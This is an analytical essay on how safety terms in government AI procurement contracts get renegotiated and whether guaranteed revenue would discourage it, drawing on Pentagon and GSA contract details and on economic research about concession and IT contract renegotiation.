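# Renegotiating safety terms in government AI contracts, and whether guaranteed revenue would prevent it

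## What government AI contracts promise, and what their safety terms say

Governments buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems from private developers under contracts that often include safety terms, which are meant to limit the harm a system might cause. Some safety terms restrict what a government agency may do with the system. Others require the developer to take steps such as testing the model, securing it or reporting changes to it.

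Either side may later want to change terms it has signed. In early 2026, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and the AI developer Anthropic disputed the terms of an existing contract. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* follows the dispute up to a court injunction that March. A developer under financial pressure also has a reason to reopen a contract, since safety work costs money and can delay a product. A government could try to remove that reason by guaranteeing the developer some revenue. Judging this idea requires knowing what governments guarantee now, which the sums in headlines don't reliably show.

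### Three forms of contract

In an ordinary purchase contract, an agency orders a specified product or service and owes the agreed price once the seller delivers. The price may be fixed, or the agency may pay the seller's costs plus a fee. The agency can normally cancel, but unless it does, the seller knows what it will sell.

In a framework contract, the agency and the seller agree on terms at the start, and the agency sets quantities later by placing separate orders as needs arise. The contract ceiling is the most the government may spend on those orders, and it does not guarantee the seller any revenue.

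US procurement rules call this form an indefinite-quantity contract. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for most federal purchasing, requires the agency to order at least a stated minimum under section *16.504 Indefinite-quantity contracts*. The minimum has to be "more than a nominal quantity", because the contract would not be binding if the agency could buy as little as it liked. But officials are to set the minimum no higher than the amount the government is "fairly certain to order". The section also includes a preference for awarding a framework to several firms, which then compete for each order.

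The guaranteed minimum can be very low. Wifcon's *FAR 16.504 (a)* collects excerpts from the US Comptroller General's rulings on bid protests. In one, the Comptroller General stated that no "magic number" makes a minimum adequate and that adequacy depends on the acquisition as a whole. One company had objected that a guaranteed minimum of $2,500 was far out of line with a $15 million order figure, and the Comptroller General remarked that it had cited no authority for the objection.

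The third form is the "other transaction", an agreement that a US agency makes outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation. According to Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, the Pentagon heavily favours this form for AI work. In a prototype agreement, the agency pays a firm to develop and test something. The regulation's rule about minimum orders does not apply, so a developer has a guaranteed sum only if the agreement includes one.

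### What a "$200 million contract" commits

When a US agency obligates money, it legally commits that money to a contract. A seller can therefore count on the obligated amount more than on the headline value, and the two can differ by a factor of a hundred or more. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), a public notice of new awards, lists all three forms.

| Award | Form | Headline value | Obligated at award | Share |
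|---|---|---|---|---|
| One support craft, Conrad Shipyard | Option on a fixed-price purchase | $28.3 million | $28.3 million | 100% |
| Aircraft electronics, Borsight | Framework | $2.18 billion | $8.8 million | 0.4% |
| Test support, American Electronic Warfare Associates | Framework | $466.7 million | None until the first order | 0% |
| Frontier AI prototype, OpenAI | Other transaction | $200 million | $2.0 million | 1% |

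Newspapers called the OpenAI award a $200 million contract, perhaps partly because the notice gives it "a value of $200,000,000" without using the word ceiling. OpenAI's own announcement described a "$200 million ceiling". Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the award was worth "up to" that sum and that the Pentagon had obligated just under $2 million. A month later, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million, but did not say how much money was committed.

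Nine months on, the government had committed little of the $200 million ceiling on OpenAI's contract. HigherGov, a company that republishes federal contract data, lists total obligations of about $2.0 million in a record last modified on 31 March 2026. The end date had moved from June 2026 to June 2027, and the award's potential value had risen by one dollar, to $1,999,999. By Poulson's reckoning, a much less well-known OpenAI contract, worth $3.5 million for training US Cyber Command staff to use its platform, was about 75 per cent larger than the amount obligated under the $200 million contract.

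The ceiling is still useful to a developer because it shows how far the relationship could grow without a new competition, and a large number may impress investors. But a firm that relied on the ceiling to justify building a data centre would bear nearly all of the demand risk, which is the risk that the customer buys less than expected or pays less for it.

### Use restrictions and safety obligations

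A use restriction is a term that the developer sets to limit what the government may do with the system. OpenAI published several in February and March 2026, when it agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the contract prohibits the government from intentionally using the system for "domestic surveillance" of Americans. The contract also forbids using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

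The surveillance clause covers only intentional use. The weapons clause is based on rules that the government writes, so it would restrict little if the government loosened them. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force at signing, so later changes would not loosen it. This is the company's own interpretation, and it chose which passages of the contract to publish.

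A contract can also restrict use by referring to a policy that the developer writes. According to OpenAI, every use under its June 2025 award had to be consistent with the company's usage policies.

A safety obligation, by contrast, requires the developer to do something or to refrain from it. A clear example is the new contract clause for large language models from the General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the buying for the rest of the US government. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days of a material change that "decreases safety guardrails or behavioral constraints". A developer may still weaken its guardrails as long as it reports the change, and the government can protect itself by suspending use of the model at any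 time.

The same clause sets other duties with time limits, which The Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) lists. Contractors must give 30 days' written notice before they add or replace a model. They must report an incident affecting government data within 72 hours of discovering it, update the agency daily until they resolve it, and preserve the evidence for 90 days. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* explains that section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 directs the Pentagon to write security requirements for firms that develop, store or host AI for it, but sets no deadline for putting them into force.

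Some provisions do not fit under either heading. OpenAI's contract cites a Pentagon directive that requires rigorous testing of AI in autonomous systems before deployment, but it is unclear from the published passage whether the company or the department must do the testing. OpenAI also says that it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the filters and monitoring software that it runs around the model. This gives the company a right that it may use to enforce the use restrictions, but nothing in the published text obliges it to keep the stack at any particular strength.

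### Who gains when a term loosens

The government usually benefits from looser use restrictions because it can then do more with what it has bought, while the developer usually benefits from looser safety obligations because they save it money or time, or reduce its exposure to penalties. The GSA clause came under both kinds of pressure during drafting.

In March, GSA released the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which would have overridden developers' use restrictions almost entirely. It would have given the government a licence to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the developer's "discretionary policies". Industry objected. The June revision dropped the broad licence and limited the government to the purposes and scope of work in each contract, according to Crowell & Moring's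 *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence in its August comments but also asked GSA to reduce compliance burdens and phase the clause in. GSA did ease the final version. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) notes that it applies only where the language model is a "material feature" of the purchase. FedScoop adds that GSA capped what a contractor owes for decommissioning after a termination for cause at 25 per cent of the affected order. The seven-day notice about weakened guardrails was in the March draft and stayed in through both rounds, so the industry gained more on scope and liability than on that duty.

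This evidence concerns bargaining over a standard text before anyone signs it, and PSC's members are contractors of many kinds, few of them frontier developers. It still shows which way each side usually leans, though either may have reason to lean the other way. A developer may want a use restriction loosened so it can sell more, and a government in a hurry may want a safety obligation loosened so it can get the model sooner. Congress allowed for the government's motive in section 1513, which tells the Pentagon to weigh the security benefits against slower AI development and deployment.

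A revenue guarantee affects the developer's reasons for wanting to change the contract, which mostly concern safety obligations. It gives the government no reason to stop pressing against a use restriction. It might even make that pressure more effective if the developer came to depend on the money and the government could threaten to withhold it.

### Renegotiation and adjustments already in the contract

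Renegotiation, or reopening, means changing the terms of a signed contract in a way the contract did not provide for. If a contract ties its price to an inflation index, a price rise that follows the index is not renegotiation. Neither is exercising an option year. According to the Department of War's notice of June 2025, for example, the Defense Contract Management Agency exercised the second of three option periods in a 2023 consulting contract and obligated a further $5.8 million. The contract already allowed the agency to do this but did not require it, so an unexercised option, like an unused ceiling, is not a commitment.

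Renegotiation can also strengthen safety terms, as OpenAI says happened with its classified agreement. The company announced the deal on 28 February 2026 and two days later published additional language, including the surveillance clause quoted above. The Intercept (2026) reports that the change followed widespread criticism of the vague original wording, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented it as a negotiated tightening of a use restriction.

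Other cases are harder to classify. Contracting officers may insert the new GSA clause into existing contracts, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. This is a renegotiation that adds safety obligations, unless the contract already allows the agency to update its standard clauses, in which case it is an adjustment. GSA's March draft would have made the distinction even harder to draw by letting the two parties revise several paragraphs, including the one on guardrail notices, whenever they placed an order. A developer and an agency could have weakened a safety obligation that way without reopening the contract, and a count of renegotiations would not have included the change.

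### What a guarantee would add

Three kinds of promise could give a developer more certainty than a ceiling does. A committed purchase is a fixed amount that the government must buy or pay for, whatever the seller's other sales. The minimum order in a framework contract is a small example. Under a revenue floor, or minimum-revenue guarantee, the state pays the difference if the firm's revenue falls below a stated level. Committed compute is computing capacity that someone has promised to buy, supply or pay for, and it matters to AI developers because training and running their models takes a lot of it.

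A government could make any of these conditional on safety. Under a conditional floor, the developer would lose the revenue floor or committed purchase if it failed to meet a stated obligation, such as completing a set of tests before release. No such arrangement appears in the public announcements of the 2025 Pentagon awards, and GSA's March draft imposed duties without promising any revenue in return. These examples are too few to show that no government has offered a frontier developer such a bargain. But they provide no test of one, so evidence on whether guarantees discourage renegotiation has to come from economic theory and from sectors where states have guaranteed private revenue.

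## Why public contracts are reopened

Economists developed much of the theory of renegotiation by studying concessions, in which a government lets a private firm build or run a highway, port or water system for a set number of years. The firm usually earns its money from users. AI contracts differ in many ways, but their suppliers also know more about their own costs than the government does and may be hard to replace. A revenue guarantee would affect only some of the causes of renegotiation.

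### Events that nobody wrote down

A contract cannot cover everything that might happen. The parties may also be unable to describe future events precisely enough for a court to verify later which of them occurred (Hart and Moore, 1988, *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*). Economists call such a contract incomplete. The parties can partly make up for the gaps by including a procedure for revising the terms, but if they don't include one, they have to bargain over any changes.

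Some safety terms are hard for a court to verify. A judge can easily check whether a developer reported an incident within 72 hours, but it is much harder to check whether the developer held back a model until it was "safe enough", because the developer and the agency could honestly disagree about the same test results. If no court can settle the question, the two sides will have to settle it themselves when it comes up, and the outcome will depend on who needs the deal more.

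### Dependence after signing

In 1968 the economist Harold Demsetz proposed an alternative to regulating natural monopolies, which are services that one firm can supply more cheaply than several. The government would auction the right to supply the service, and competition among bidders would keep the price down. Crocker and Masten (1996) trace much of modern contracting theory to replies by Oliver Williamson and Victor Goldberg. Williamson (1976), in *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies*, used cable television as his test case and argued that, when technology and demand are uncertain, such auctions work much less well than their supporters supposed.

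Williamson's main point was that competition ends once the winner has signed and invested. UBS's *Oliver Williamson* gives an example from Oliver Hart, who built on Williamson's work. Many power companies could build a plant next to a given coal mine, so at first the mine deals with a competitive market. Once one of them has built there, the mine and the plant have few alternatives to each other. Williamson called this the "fundamental transformation". It permits hold-up, in which one side exploits the other's dependence to extract better terms after the other has invested in the deal.

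Either the government or the firm can reopen a contract. *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (Guasch, 2004) describes governments that are tempted to impose worse terms on a firm once it has sunk costs, which it cannot recover by leaving. *Renegotiation of Concession Contracts in Latin America* (Guasch, Laffont and Straub, 2002) gives the example of a mayor who cuts water charges during a re-election campaign. Investors anticipate this risk and want compensation for it. The 2002 paper cites estimates that it adds 2 to 6 percentage points to a firm's cost of capital, and a 5-point increase would require charges about 20 per cent higher. The firm also has advantages, because the rival bidders have gone and it knows far more about the service than the regulator does.

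Hold-up theory implies that a party becomes vulnerable once it has made an investment it cannot recover. Engel, Fischer and Galetovic (2006), in *Renegotiation Without Holdup*, therefore find it odd that highway firms so often get better terms after they have built the road. A government could hand a finished highway to another operator, so the firm's threat to walk away should not be credible. They accept that this reasoning fails for a sewage system, where the incumbent's knowledge is hard to replace.

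A frontier AI model probably falls between the two. The Pentagon made similar awards to four developers in 2025, so it has other suppliers to turn to. But a developer would know that an agency that had built its software and trained its staff around one model would be slow to switch.

### Bids that count on better terms

Some firms bid for a contract already planning to renegotiate it. Suppose a road costs $100 million to build, and a firm believes it has an even chance of obtaining another $20 million after it wins the contract. It can bid $90 million and still break even on average. A rival that intends to keep to its contract has to bid at least $100 million to break even, so it loses. The auction therefore favours the firm most confident of reopening the deal, which may not be the firm that would do the best work.

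*Soft Budgets and Renegotiations in Public-Private Partnerships* (Engel, Fischer and Galetovic, 2009) derives this behaviour from a model and finds that Chilean contract data are consistent with the model's predictions. *Renegotiating Public-Private Partnerships* (Sarmento and Renneboog, 2017) also reports evidence of opportunistic bidding, based on 254 renegotiations in Portugal between 1995 and 2012.

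Rarer renegotiation does not necessarily cost less. If the firm in the example had only a one-in-four chance of reopening the contract, it would need to gain $40 million from doing so, rather than $20 million, to justify the same low bid. Engel and colleagues derive this result more formally in their 2006 paper. The paper also implies that a firm may earn no unusual profit overall, because competition forces it to give up the expected gain in advance through a lower bid.

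A bidder for an AI contract could similarly promise extensive safety testing to win the award, expecting to trim the promise later. An agency that compared bids partly on safety commitments would then have picked the developer least likely to honour them. The published record of the 2025 awards does not show whether any developer did this.

### Rescuing a firm that the government needs

Officials sometimes give a firm better terms because it would otherwise fail and the service would stop. A firm that expects such a rescue has a soft budget constraint. The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the term around 1980 to describe state-owned firms in socialist economies, whose managers could overspend because they expected the state to cover the loss. In 1995 Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin published a model in which the same problem arises whenever a funder cannot commit in advance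 to stop funding a bad project.

The argument depends on money already spent. A government might have spent $100 million on a system that needs another $30 million to finish and will then be worth $50 million. The first $100 million cannot be recovered, so it makes sense to pay the $30 million. But the government would never have started if it had known the full cost. The firm may have known it and kept quiet, because it could predict that the government would pay to finish the system.

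Waiving a safety obligation would be a tempting way for a government to rescue a developer, because it saves the developer money without adding to public spending that year. The people the obligation protected are left with the risk. Guaranteed revenue might make such a rescue less necessary, but it might also strengthen the developer's belief that the government will not let it fail.

### Spending outside the budget

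Engel and colleagues explain their highway puzzle by what the government gains from renegotiating. New public works can help it win an election, but borrowing to pay for them normally requires the legislature's approval, and the opposition has a reason to refuse. If officials instead ask a highway firm to build extra works now and repay it with higher tolls or a longer concession, they have in effect borrowed the money without a vote.

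The paper's model has two periods, each representing one term of office. Congress would divide spending equally between them. The government in power prefers to spend more in the first period, partly because it may not be in office for the second and partly because the spending improves its chance of re-election. After the firm has built what Congress approved, the government and the firm agree on additional works. The government gets the spending plan it wanted regardless of how bargaining power is divided.

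By May 2002, Chile's public works ministry had agreed to 31 changes to highway contracts, all of which added construction work. The changes were worth $518 million, on projects first valued at $3.4 billion. The ministry negotiated them without public review. Some of the additions may have corrected design mistakes rather than bringing spending forward.

In a later round of Chilean renegotiations, revenue guarantees were a result of reopening contracts rather than a way to prevent it. Traffic grew more slowly than expected after a recession began in 1998, and the highway firms asked for new contracts. The government offered to guarantee the toll revenue that each firm would have collected if traffic had grown by 4, 4.5 or 5 per cent a year. If actual revenue fell short, the government would extend the concession by up to almost ten years and then pay any remaining shortfall. In return, the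 firms provided $171 million of extra works, about 7.8 per cent of the $2.2 billion guaranteed.

Le Squeren and Moore (2017) suggest that approaching local elections also lead French mayors to renegotiate municipal contracts, a pattern that should not appear in contracts between private parties. To remedy the Chilean problem, Engel and colleagues (2009) propose counting the investment as current government spending, which in their model removes the incentive to expand spending through renegotiation.

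US agencies generally pay AI developers from money Congress has appropriated, so officials have less room to borrow in this way. A revenue floor could make such borrowing easier if one administration could sign the guarantee and leave a later one to pay.

### A model of imperfect enforcement

None of these accounts explains why two sides that can foresee a renegotiation don't write its result into the original contract. Much of contract theory assumes that they do, so nobody in those models ever renegotiates. Guasch and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the regulator cannot always enforce what the firm signed. Their model covers only renegotiations that firms initiate.

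The regulator offers a contract, and the firm must accept or reject it before learning how expensive the service will be to run. The cost per unit is β − e, where β is an underlying cost level, either low or high, and e is the managers' effort to reduce costs. The regulator later sees the total cost but not β or e separately, so it cannot tell whether a high cost comes from a high β or from low effort.

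The firm accepts if it expects at least to break even on average:

νU₁ + (1 − ν)U₂ ≥ 0

Here ν is the probability that costs turn out low, U₁ is the firm's net gain if they do, and U₂ is its net gain if they turn out high. The contract can therefore impose a loss when costs are high, as long as the firm profits enough when they are low to balance it. This is efficient as long as everyone keeps to the contract. But once a firm discovers that its costs are high, it is sure to lose money and wants to get out of the contract.

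What happens next depends on enforcement. With probability π(x) the regulator holds the firm to the contract, where x is the amount the government spends on its ability to enforce. Otherwise it has to renegotiate. The probability of renegotiation is then:

(1 − ν)(1 − π(x))

If 30 per cent of firms turn out to have high costs and the regulator can enforce contracts 60 per cent of the time, firms will reopen 12 per cent of contracts. If a recession raised the high-cost share to 50 per cent, they would reopen 20 per cent. In the model, a fall in demand has the same effect as a rise in costs, and a revenue guarantee could plausibly help when demand falls.

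The model also predicts how much a firm gets when talks succeed:

(δW + H) / 2λ − F / 2

W is the value of the service to society, and δ is the fraction of it that remains after the cost and delay of renegotiating. H is what the government loses if the talks fail, F is the investment the firm has sunk, and λ is the extra burden on the economy of raising a dollar in tax. The formula covers hold-up in both directions, since a firm does better when the government badly needs the service and worse when the firm has a lot of its own money at stake.

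One surprising prediction is that formal arbitration rules will increase renegotiation, because they make it less costly and so give the government less reason to pay for enforcement. A government closely aligned with the firm's owners will also enforce less. A minimum income guarantee should make firms less eager to renegotiate, but it also weakens their incentive to control costs. According to the paper, governments are more likely to offer guarantees for risky projects, which makes it hard to compare guaranteed contracts with others.

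Guasch and colleagues wrote about developing countries and treat renegotiation as a secondary matter where institutions are strong. Engel and colleagues cite earlier research that found renegotiation common in industrial countries too, so weak courts cannot be the whole explanation. In AI contracts, π could be low even with excellent courts, because an agency that cannot tell whether a developer ran its safety tests properly has no evidence of a breach to bring to court.

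### When it pays to ask

A simple condition brings these causes together. A party has a reason to ask for new terms when

pG > c + qV

where

- p is the probability that the other side agrees;
- G is what the party gains if it does;
- c is the cost of asking, including legal fees, management time and damage to its reputation;
- q is the probability that asking ends the contract;
- V is what the party would lose if the contract ended, compared with carrying on under the present terms.

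Suppose a government contract is worth $40 million to a developer over its remaining term. The contract requires a round of safety tests, and dropping them would save the developer $10 million. The developer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the agency will agree to drop them and a 5 per cent chance that it will end the contract instead. Preparing the request costs $0.5 million. The expected gain from asking is 0.3 × $10 million, or $3 million. The expected cost is $0.5 million plus 0.05 × $40 million, or $2.5 million. Asking therefore has an expected net gain of $0.5 million.

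If the chance of losing the contract were 10 per cent, the expected cost would rise to $4.5 million and the developer would not ask to renegotiate. But if the contract were worth only $10 million, the expected cost at the same risk would be $1.5 million and the developer would ask, because it would have little to lose from cancellation.

The enforcement model is a special case of this condition in which c is zero, because asking has no cost of its own. The request succeeds if the regulator cannot enforce the contract and the talks do not break down. If the talks break down, the firm loses its investment. A firm that bid low has more to gain from new terms and less to lose from cancellation. When the government cannot replace the supplier, or wants something for itself from the renegotiation, p is higher and q is lower.

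V should also include future business. *Renegotiations and Renewals of Public Contracts* (Beuve and Saussier, 2021) reviews economic models that show how the threat of not renewing a contract can make a firm perform better. Public procurement law can weaken this threat. In 2009 the Administrative Court of Paris penalised a public authority for disqualifying a bidder because of a bad previous experience, and made it rerun the tender.

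The same condition applies to a government that wants a use restriction loosened. For the government, V is the value of continued access to the model, which falls as rival developers offer something comparable. The condition assumes that each side gives equal weight to gains and losses, but a firm about to run out of cash might risk a request that does not meet the condition.

### Renegotiation that repairs a contract

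Most of this theory treats renegotiation as a way of taking money from the other side. *The Dark and Bright Sides of Renegotiation* (de Brux, 2010) disputes that view with case studies of two transport concessions. De Brux found that when both parties valued their future relationship, they looked for changes that would be sustainable and profitable for both, while still pursuing their own interests. Two cases can show that cooperation happens but not how often. The working-paper version also lists an affiliation between de Brux and Vinci, a French company that operates concessions.

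Beuve and Saussier examined 252 expired contracts between a large French car-park operator and 136 public authorities, which the parties had renegotiated 782 times in total. More frequent renegotiation was associated with a higher chance that the authority would renew the contract with the same firm, but only up to a point, after which the chance fell. This pattern appeared only where authorities had some discretion in choosing the winner, as one would expect if they were rewarding a firm that had been reasonable to deal with.

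The study uses renewal as an indirect measure of a renegotiation's benefits, on the grounds that they are nearly impossible to measure directly. It looks at car parks partly because an unhappy authority can easily find another operator, so renewal probably does reflect the authority's satisfaction. But the renewal figures would not show whether drivers paid more under the new terms. This is a serious limitation for safety terms, which often protect people who have no part in the contract.

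Even so, the favourable view is especially persuasive for AI. A highway changes little over 20 years, whereas a developer may replace its model several times within one contract. GSA's new clause provides for this with a notice period for model changes. A test designed for the first model could miss a dangerous capability in a later one, or keep costing money after it stops producing useful information. Unless the contract includes a way to update the test, the parties can fix either problem only by renegotiating.

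Guasch and colleagues distinguish renegotiations that fill a gap in the contract, leaving at least one party better off and none worse off, from those that exploit weak enforcement to shift money from one party to the other. When the term is a safety term, the people it protects have to count among those who might be left worse off. A request to replace an outdated test with a better one would normally meet that standard, but a request to drop a working test because a rival is about to release a product would not, even if the agency willingly agreed.

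It can be hard for an agency to tell whether a developer wants to drop a test because it is obsolete or because it is expensive. The developer usually knows more about its model than the agency does, so it can claim that an expensive test is obsolete, much as a firm can blame bad luck for high costs caused by poor management. Making every request risky for the developer would discourage some of these false claims, but it would also discourage developers from admitting that a test no longer works. An agency able to evaluate the model itself could refuse to drop useful tests without punishing developers who report obsolete ones.

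## How often public contracts are renegotiated, by whom and with what result

Guasch compiled data for the World Bank on about 1,000 infrastructure concessions that Latin American and Caribbean governments awarded between the mid-1980s and 2000. His main tables cover 942 concessions in 17 countries. Firms and governments had renegotiated 30 per cent of those 942, but the rate varied widely by sector.

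| Sector | Concessions | Renegotiated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications | 273 | 3 | 1% |
| Energy | 256 | 25 | 10% |
| Transport | 276 | 151 | 55% |
| Water and sanitation | 137 | 102 | 74% |
| All sectors | 942 | 281 | 30% |
| All except telecommunications | 669 | 278 | 42% |

Guasch counts only significant changes that the contract did not provide for. These changes could affect tariffs (the prices that users pay), investment plans, exclusive rights, guarantees, fees, coverage targets, service standards or the length of the concession. The table shows the share of concessions that the parties renegotiated at least once, so a contract changed five times counts the same as one changed once.

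Guasch also gives the rate without telecommunications because governments had sold nearly all their telephone companies outright instead of granting concessions. Neither average describes a typical contract, and the mix of sectors can distort other comparisons too. Outside telecommunications, for example, the parties renegotiated 46 per cent of concessions awarded by competitive bidding but only 8 per cent of those that a government negotiated directly with one firm. Guasch argues that a firm negotiating alone gets good terms at the start and so has less reason to ask for better ones. But 143 of the 184 directly negotiated concessions were in energy, where renegotiation was rare. If each concession had followed the average for its sector, the rates would have been about 51 per cent for competitive bidding and 20 per cent for direct negotiation, so the sector mix could explain most of the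 gap. In Guasch's regression analysis, competitive bidding still accounts for a difference of 10 to 20 percentage points.

The concessions were supposed to run for 15 to 30 years, but 60 per cent of the renegotiated ones had been reopened within three years of the award and 85 per cent within four. Guasch puts the average time to renegotiation at 2.2 years overall, 3.1 in transport and 1.6 in water. These averages are slightly inconsistent, because transport and water account for 253 of the 281 cases and their combined average would be about 2.5 years. The data also stop around 2000, when many of the contracts were only a few years old, so they leave out concessions first reopened later and make renegotiation look faster than it would over the full life of the contracts.

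### Who asked, and what they got

Firms alone requested 61 per cent of the renegotiations, governments alone 26 per cent, and both together the rest. Firms usually argued that something had upset the contract's financial balance. Governments cited new priorities, political concerns, slow progress or a firm's failure to do what it had promised.

The party that carried the risk was more likely to request renegotiation. Under a price cap, which limits what the firm may charge and leaves it to absorb higher costs, firms made 83 per cent of the requests and governments 6 per cent. Where the regulator set prices to give the firm a permitted rate of return, governments made 34 per cent and firms 26 per cent.

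The next table gives the results as shares of renegotiated concessions. A single renegotiation could change several terms.

| Term | Changed in the firm's favour | Changed against the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines for required investment | 69% | 18% |
| Amount of required investment | 62% | Not reported |
| Tariffs | 62% | 19% |
| Costs passed automatically to users | 59% | Not reported |
| Assets on which the firm may earn a return | 46% | 22% |
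| Length of the concession | 38% | Not reported |
| Annual fee paid to the government | 31% | 17% |

These figures show the direction of each change but not its size or the reason for it. A firm that borrowed in dollars and collected revenue in pesos might need a large tariff increase after a devaluation to recover even part of its loss. Guasch still concludes that renegotiation, on average, left users worse off.

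The investment duties are the closest counterpart in these data to a developer's safety obligations, because they cost the firm money and benefit people who did not sign the contract, such as households waiting for a water connection. Firms obtained later investment deadlines in 69 per cent of renegotiated concessions, or about 29 per cent of all concessions outside telecommunications. Governments may face less political resistance when they loosen a safety obligation, because the public might never learn that a developer had run fewer tests, whereas an unbuilt water main is easy to see.

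### When the government reopens the contract

*Concessions of Infrastructure in Latin America* (Guasch, Laffont and Straub, 2006) studied government-led renegotiation separately, using 307 transport and water concessions from Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Mexico. The parties had renegotiated 162 of these, counting renegotiations requested by either side, after an average of 3.5 years.

Several of the paper's examples involve a change of government or an approaching election. In Brazil, the regional government of Pernambuco cut the tolls on a private road shortly before an election, and a mayor of Limeira refused a water tariff increase that should have been automatic, arguing that the contract his predecessor had signed was unfair. In Tucumán, Argentina, a new government tried in 1995 to limit tariff increases that the previous one had agreed to, and the water company abandoned the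 concession the next year.

Elections affected the overall rate of renegotiation less than the presence of a regulator did. Guasch estimates that the electoral cycle raised the probability of renegotiation by 3 to 5 percentage points, while having a regulatory body in place lowered it by 20 to 40. Guasch and colleagues find that an experienced and independent regulator mattered most where governance was weak and political expropriation was likely.

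The Limeira and Pernambuco cases also suggest that a count of amended contracts could understate how often governments depart from what they signed. Refusing to honour a term has much the same effect as renegotiating it, but may leave the written contract unchanged. An agency could likewise disregard a use restriction in an AI contract without asking the developer to amend it.

### Later counts

More recent studies cover a wider range of countries but fewer projects. A 2018 study by the Global Infrastructure Hub, an organisation set up by the G20 governments, examined public-private partnerships (PPPs), a type of long-term contract that includes concessions. It found that 48 of the 146 projects with data, or 33 per cent, had been renegotiated. The rate was 58 per cent in Latin America and 42 per cent in transport. Tariff changes were the most common result. There were 13 increases and 10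 decreases, a much more even split than in Guasch's data, and six of the decreases were in Brazil.

The Global Infrastructure Hub's *PPP contract management* reports on a larger set of 250 projects. The parties had renegotiated almost 20 per cent of the projects by the fourth year after the financing was in place and 45 per cent by the tenth. Renegotiation was slower than in Guasch's transport and water concessions, although the two studies differ in countries, sectors and periods.

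Part of the difference may come from changes in the law. *The Renegotiation of PPP Contracts* (Guasch, Benitez and colleagues, 2014) describes improved rules and practices in many Latin American countries, including Peru from 2008 and Chile from 2010. Practice also varies between countries. According to a presentation to the International Transport Forum, road contracts in Colombia had seven times as many renegotiations as those in Chile or Peru between 1993 and 2010.

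The World Bank says that public-private partnerships are renegotiated much more often than similar private contracts. It cites Odebrecht, a construction company that won public contracts with very low bids and then renegotiated them, in a scandal that also involved bribery.

### Highway paving in California

Governments also change ordinary purchase contracts, in which they pay the seller directly. When California's transport department, Caltrans, buys highway paving, its engineers estimate how much asphalt and other material the job needs, contractors bid a price for each unit, and the lowest estimated total wins. The quantities used almost never match the estimates. Sometimes the job itself has to change, for instance because the ground under the road turns out to be unstable.

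Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2014), in *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, estimated what such changes cost. Their 2007 draft covers 414 contracts from 1999 and 2000. The average winning bid was $3.2 million, and Caltrans, California's transportation department, paid on average about $155,000 more than the bid. Some of that difference came from adjustments that the contracts allowed for, rather than from renegotiation.

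The extra payment leaves out costs that contractors had already included in their bids. Changes disrupt the work, and the two sides spend time arguing about who should pay for them. The paper calls these adaptation costs and infers them from firms' bids. If contractors expected an extra dollar of pure profit from later changes, competition should make them bid a dollar less. In the draft, bids instead rose by about $2 for each dollar that contractors stood to receive from certain kinds of change, which implies that those changes cost them more than they brought in.

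The published estimate puts adaptation costs at 7.5 to 14 per cent of the winning bid, or about $240,000 to $450,000 on a $3.2 million contract. This is well above the visible overrun. The method assumes that contractors can foresee the changes, which they can probably do only roughly.

The equivalent costs of changing a safety term would include redesigning a test, repeating work and negotiating over who pays. Both sides would bear them even when the change was a good one. But rewriting a test may be cheaper than changing a half-built road, so the percentage may not apply to AI.

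### Information technology contracts

Information technology (IT) contracts resemble AI contracts more closely than road contracts do. In *Winning by Default*, Kang and Miller (2021) studied 6,981 US federal IT and telecommunications contracts that began in the fiscal years 2004 to 2015. The average final price was 8 per cent above the starting price, and the average contract lasted about 298 days instead of the planned 210, which is 41 per cent longer.

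Most of the price growth probably did not come from renegotiation. Of the average increase of about $27,000, nearly $23,000 came from funding changes and from options already in the contracts. Changes to the work added about $6,000, less than 2 per cent of the starting price, and small administrative corrections reduced the total slightly. The $6,000 average may hide larger changes, because the category for changed work also includes terminations, which can reduce what the government pays.

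The sample also leaves out the contracts most like the frontier AI awards. Kang and Miller excluded frameworks without fixed quantities and contracts with an initial value of $1 million or more, including options. Other transaction agreements, such as OpenAI's 2025 award, are also outside the sample.

*Contractual Flexibility, Rent Seeking, and Renegotiation Design* (Susarla, 2012) examines the results of renegotiation, not its frequency, in 141 contracts for outsourced IT services. It identifies amendments that made the arrangement more valuable without leaving either party worse off. These amendments were associated with flexibility clauses, the vendor's right to reuse know-how, and the right to terminate for convenience, which allows a customer to cancel even if the vendor has done nothing wrong.

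The right to cancel may have helped by giving the customer a way out if the vendor demanded too much, even though such a right might be expected to make a vendor wary of investing in the relationship. The association does not prove this, but Susarla reports that the results hold after accounting for the possibility that the parties chose these clauses because they expected to need them. A purchase commitment that limited the right to cancel could remove some of this protection.

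*Auctioning IT Contracts with Renegotiable Scope* presents a model in which a buyer sometimes does better by leaving part of the work to be negotiated later, because the prospect of more business encourages the vendor to invest. An agency could do this with new features while keeping its safety terms fixed.

### Safety and quality terms in the data

None of these datasets counts renegotiations of safety terms separately from changes in price. Guasch includes service standards in his definition of renegotiation, but his table of results has no entry for them. Kang and Miller group the reasons for contract changes into work changes, options and funding, and administrative actions. If an agency dropped a security test from a software contract, the change could appear as a work change, or it could leave their figures unchanged if it affected neither the price nor the schedule.

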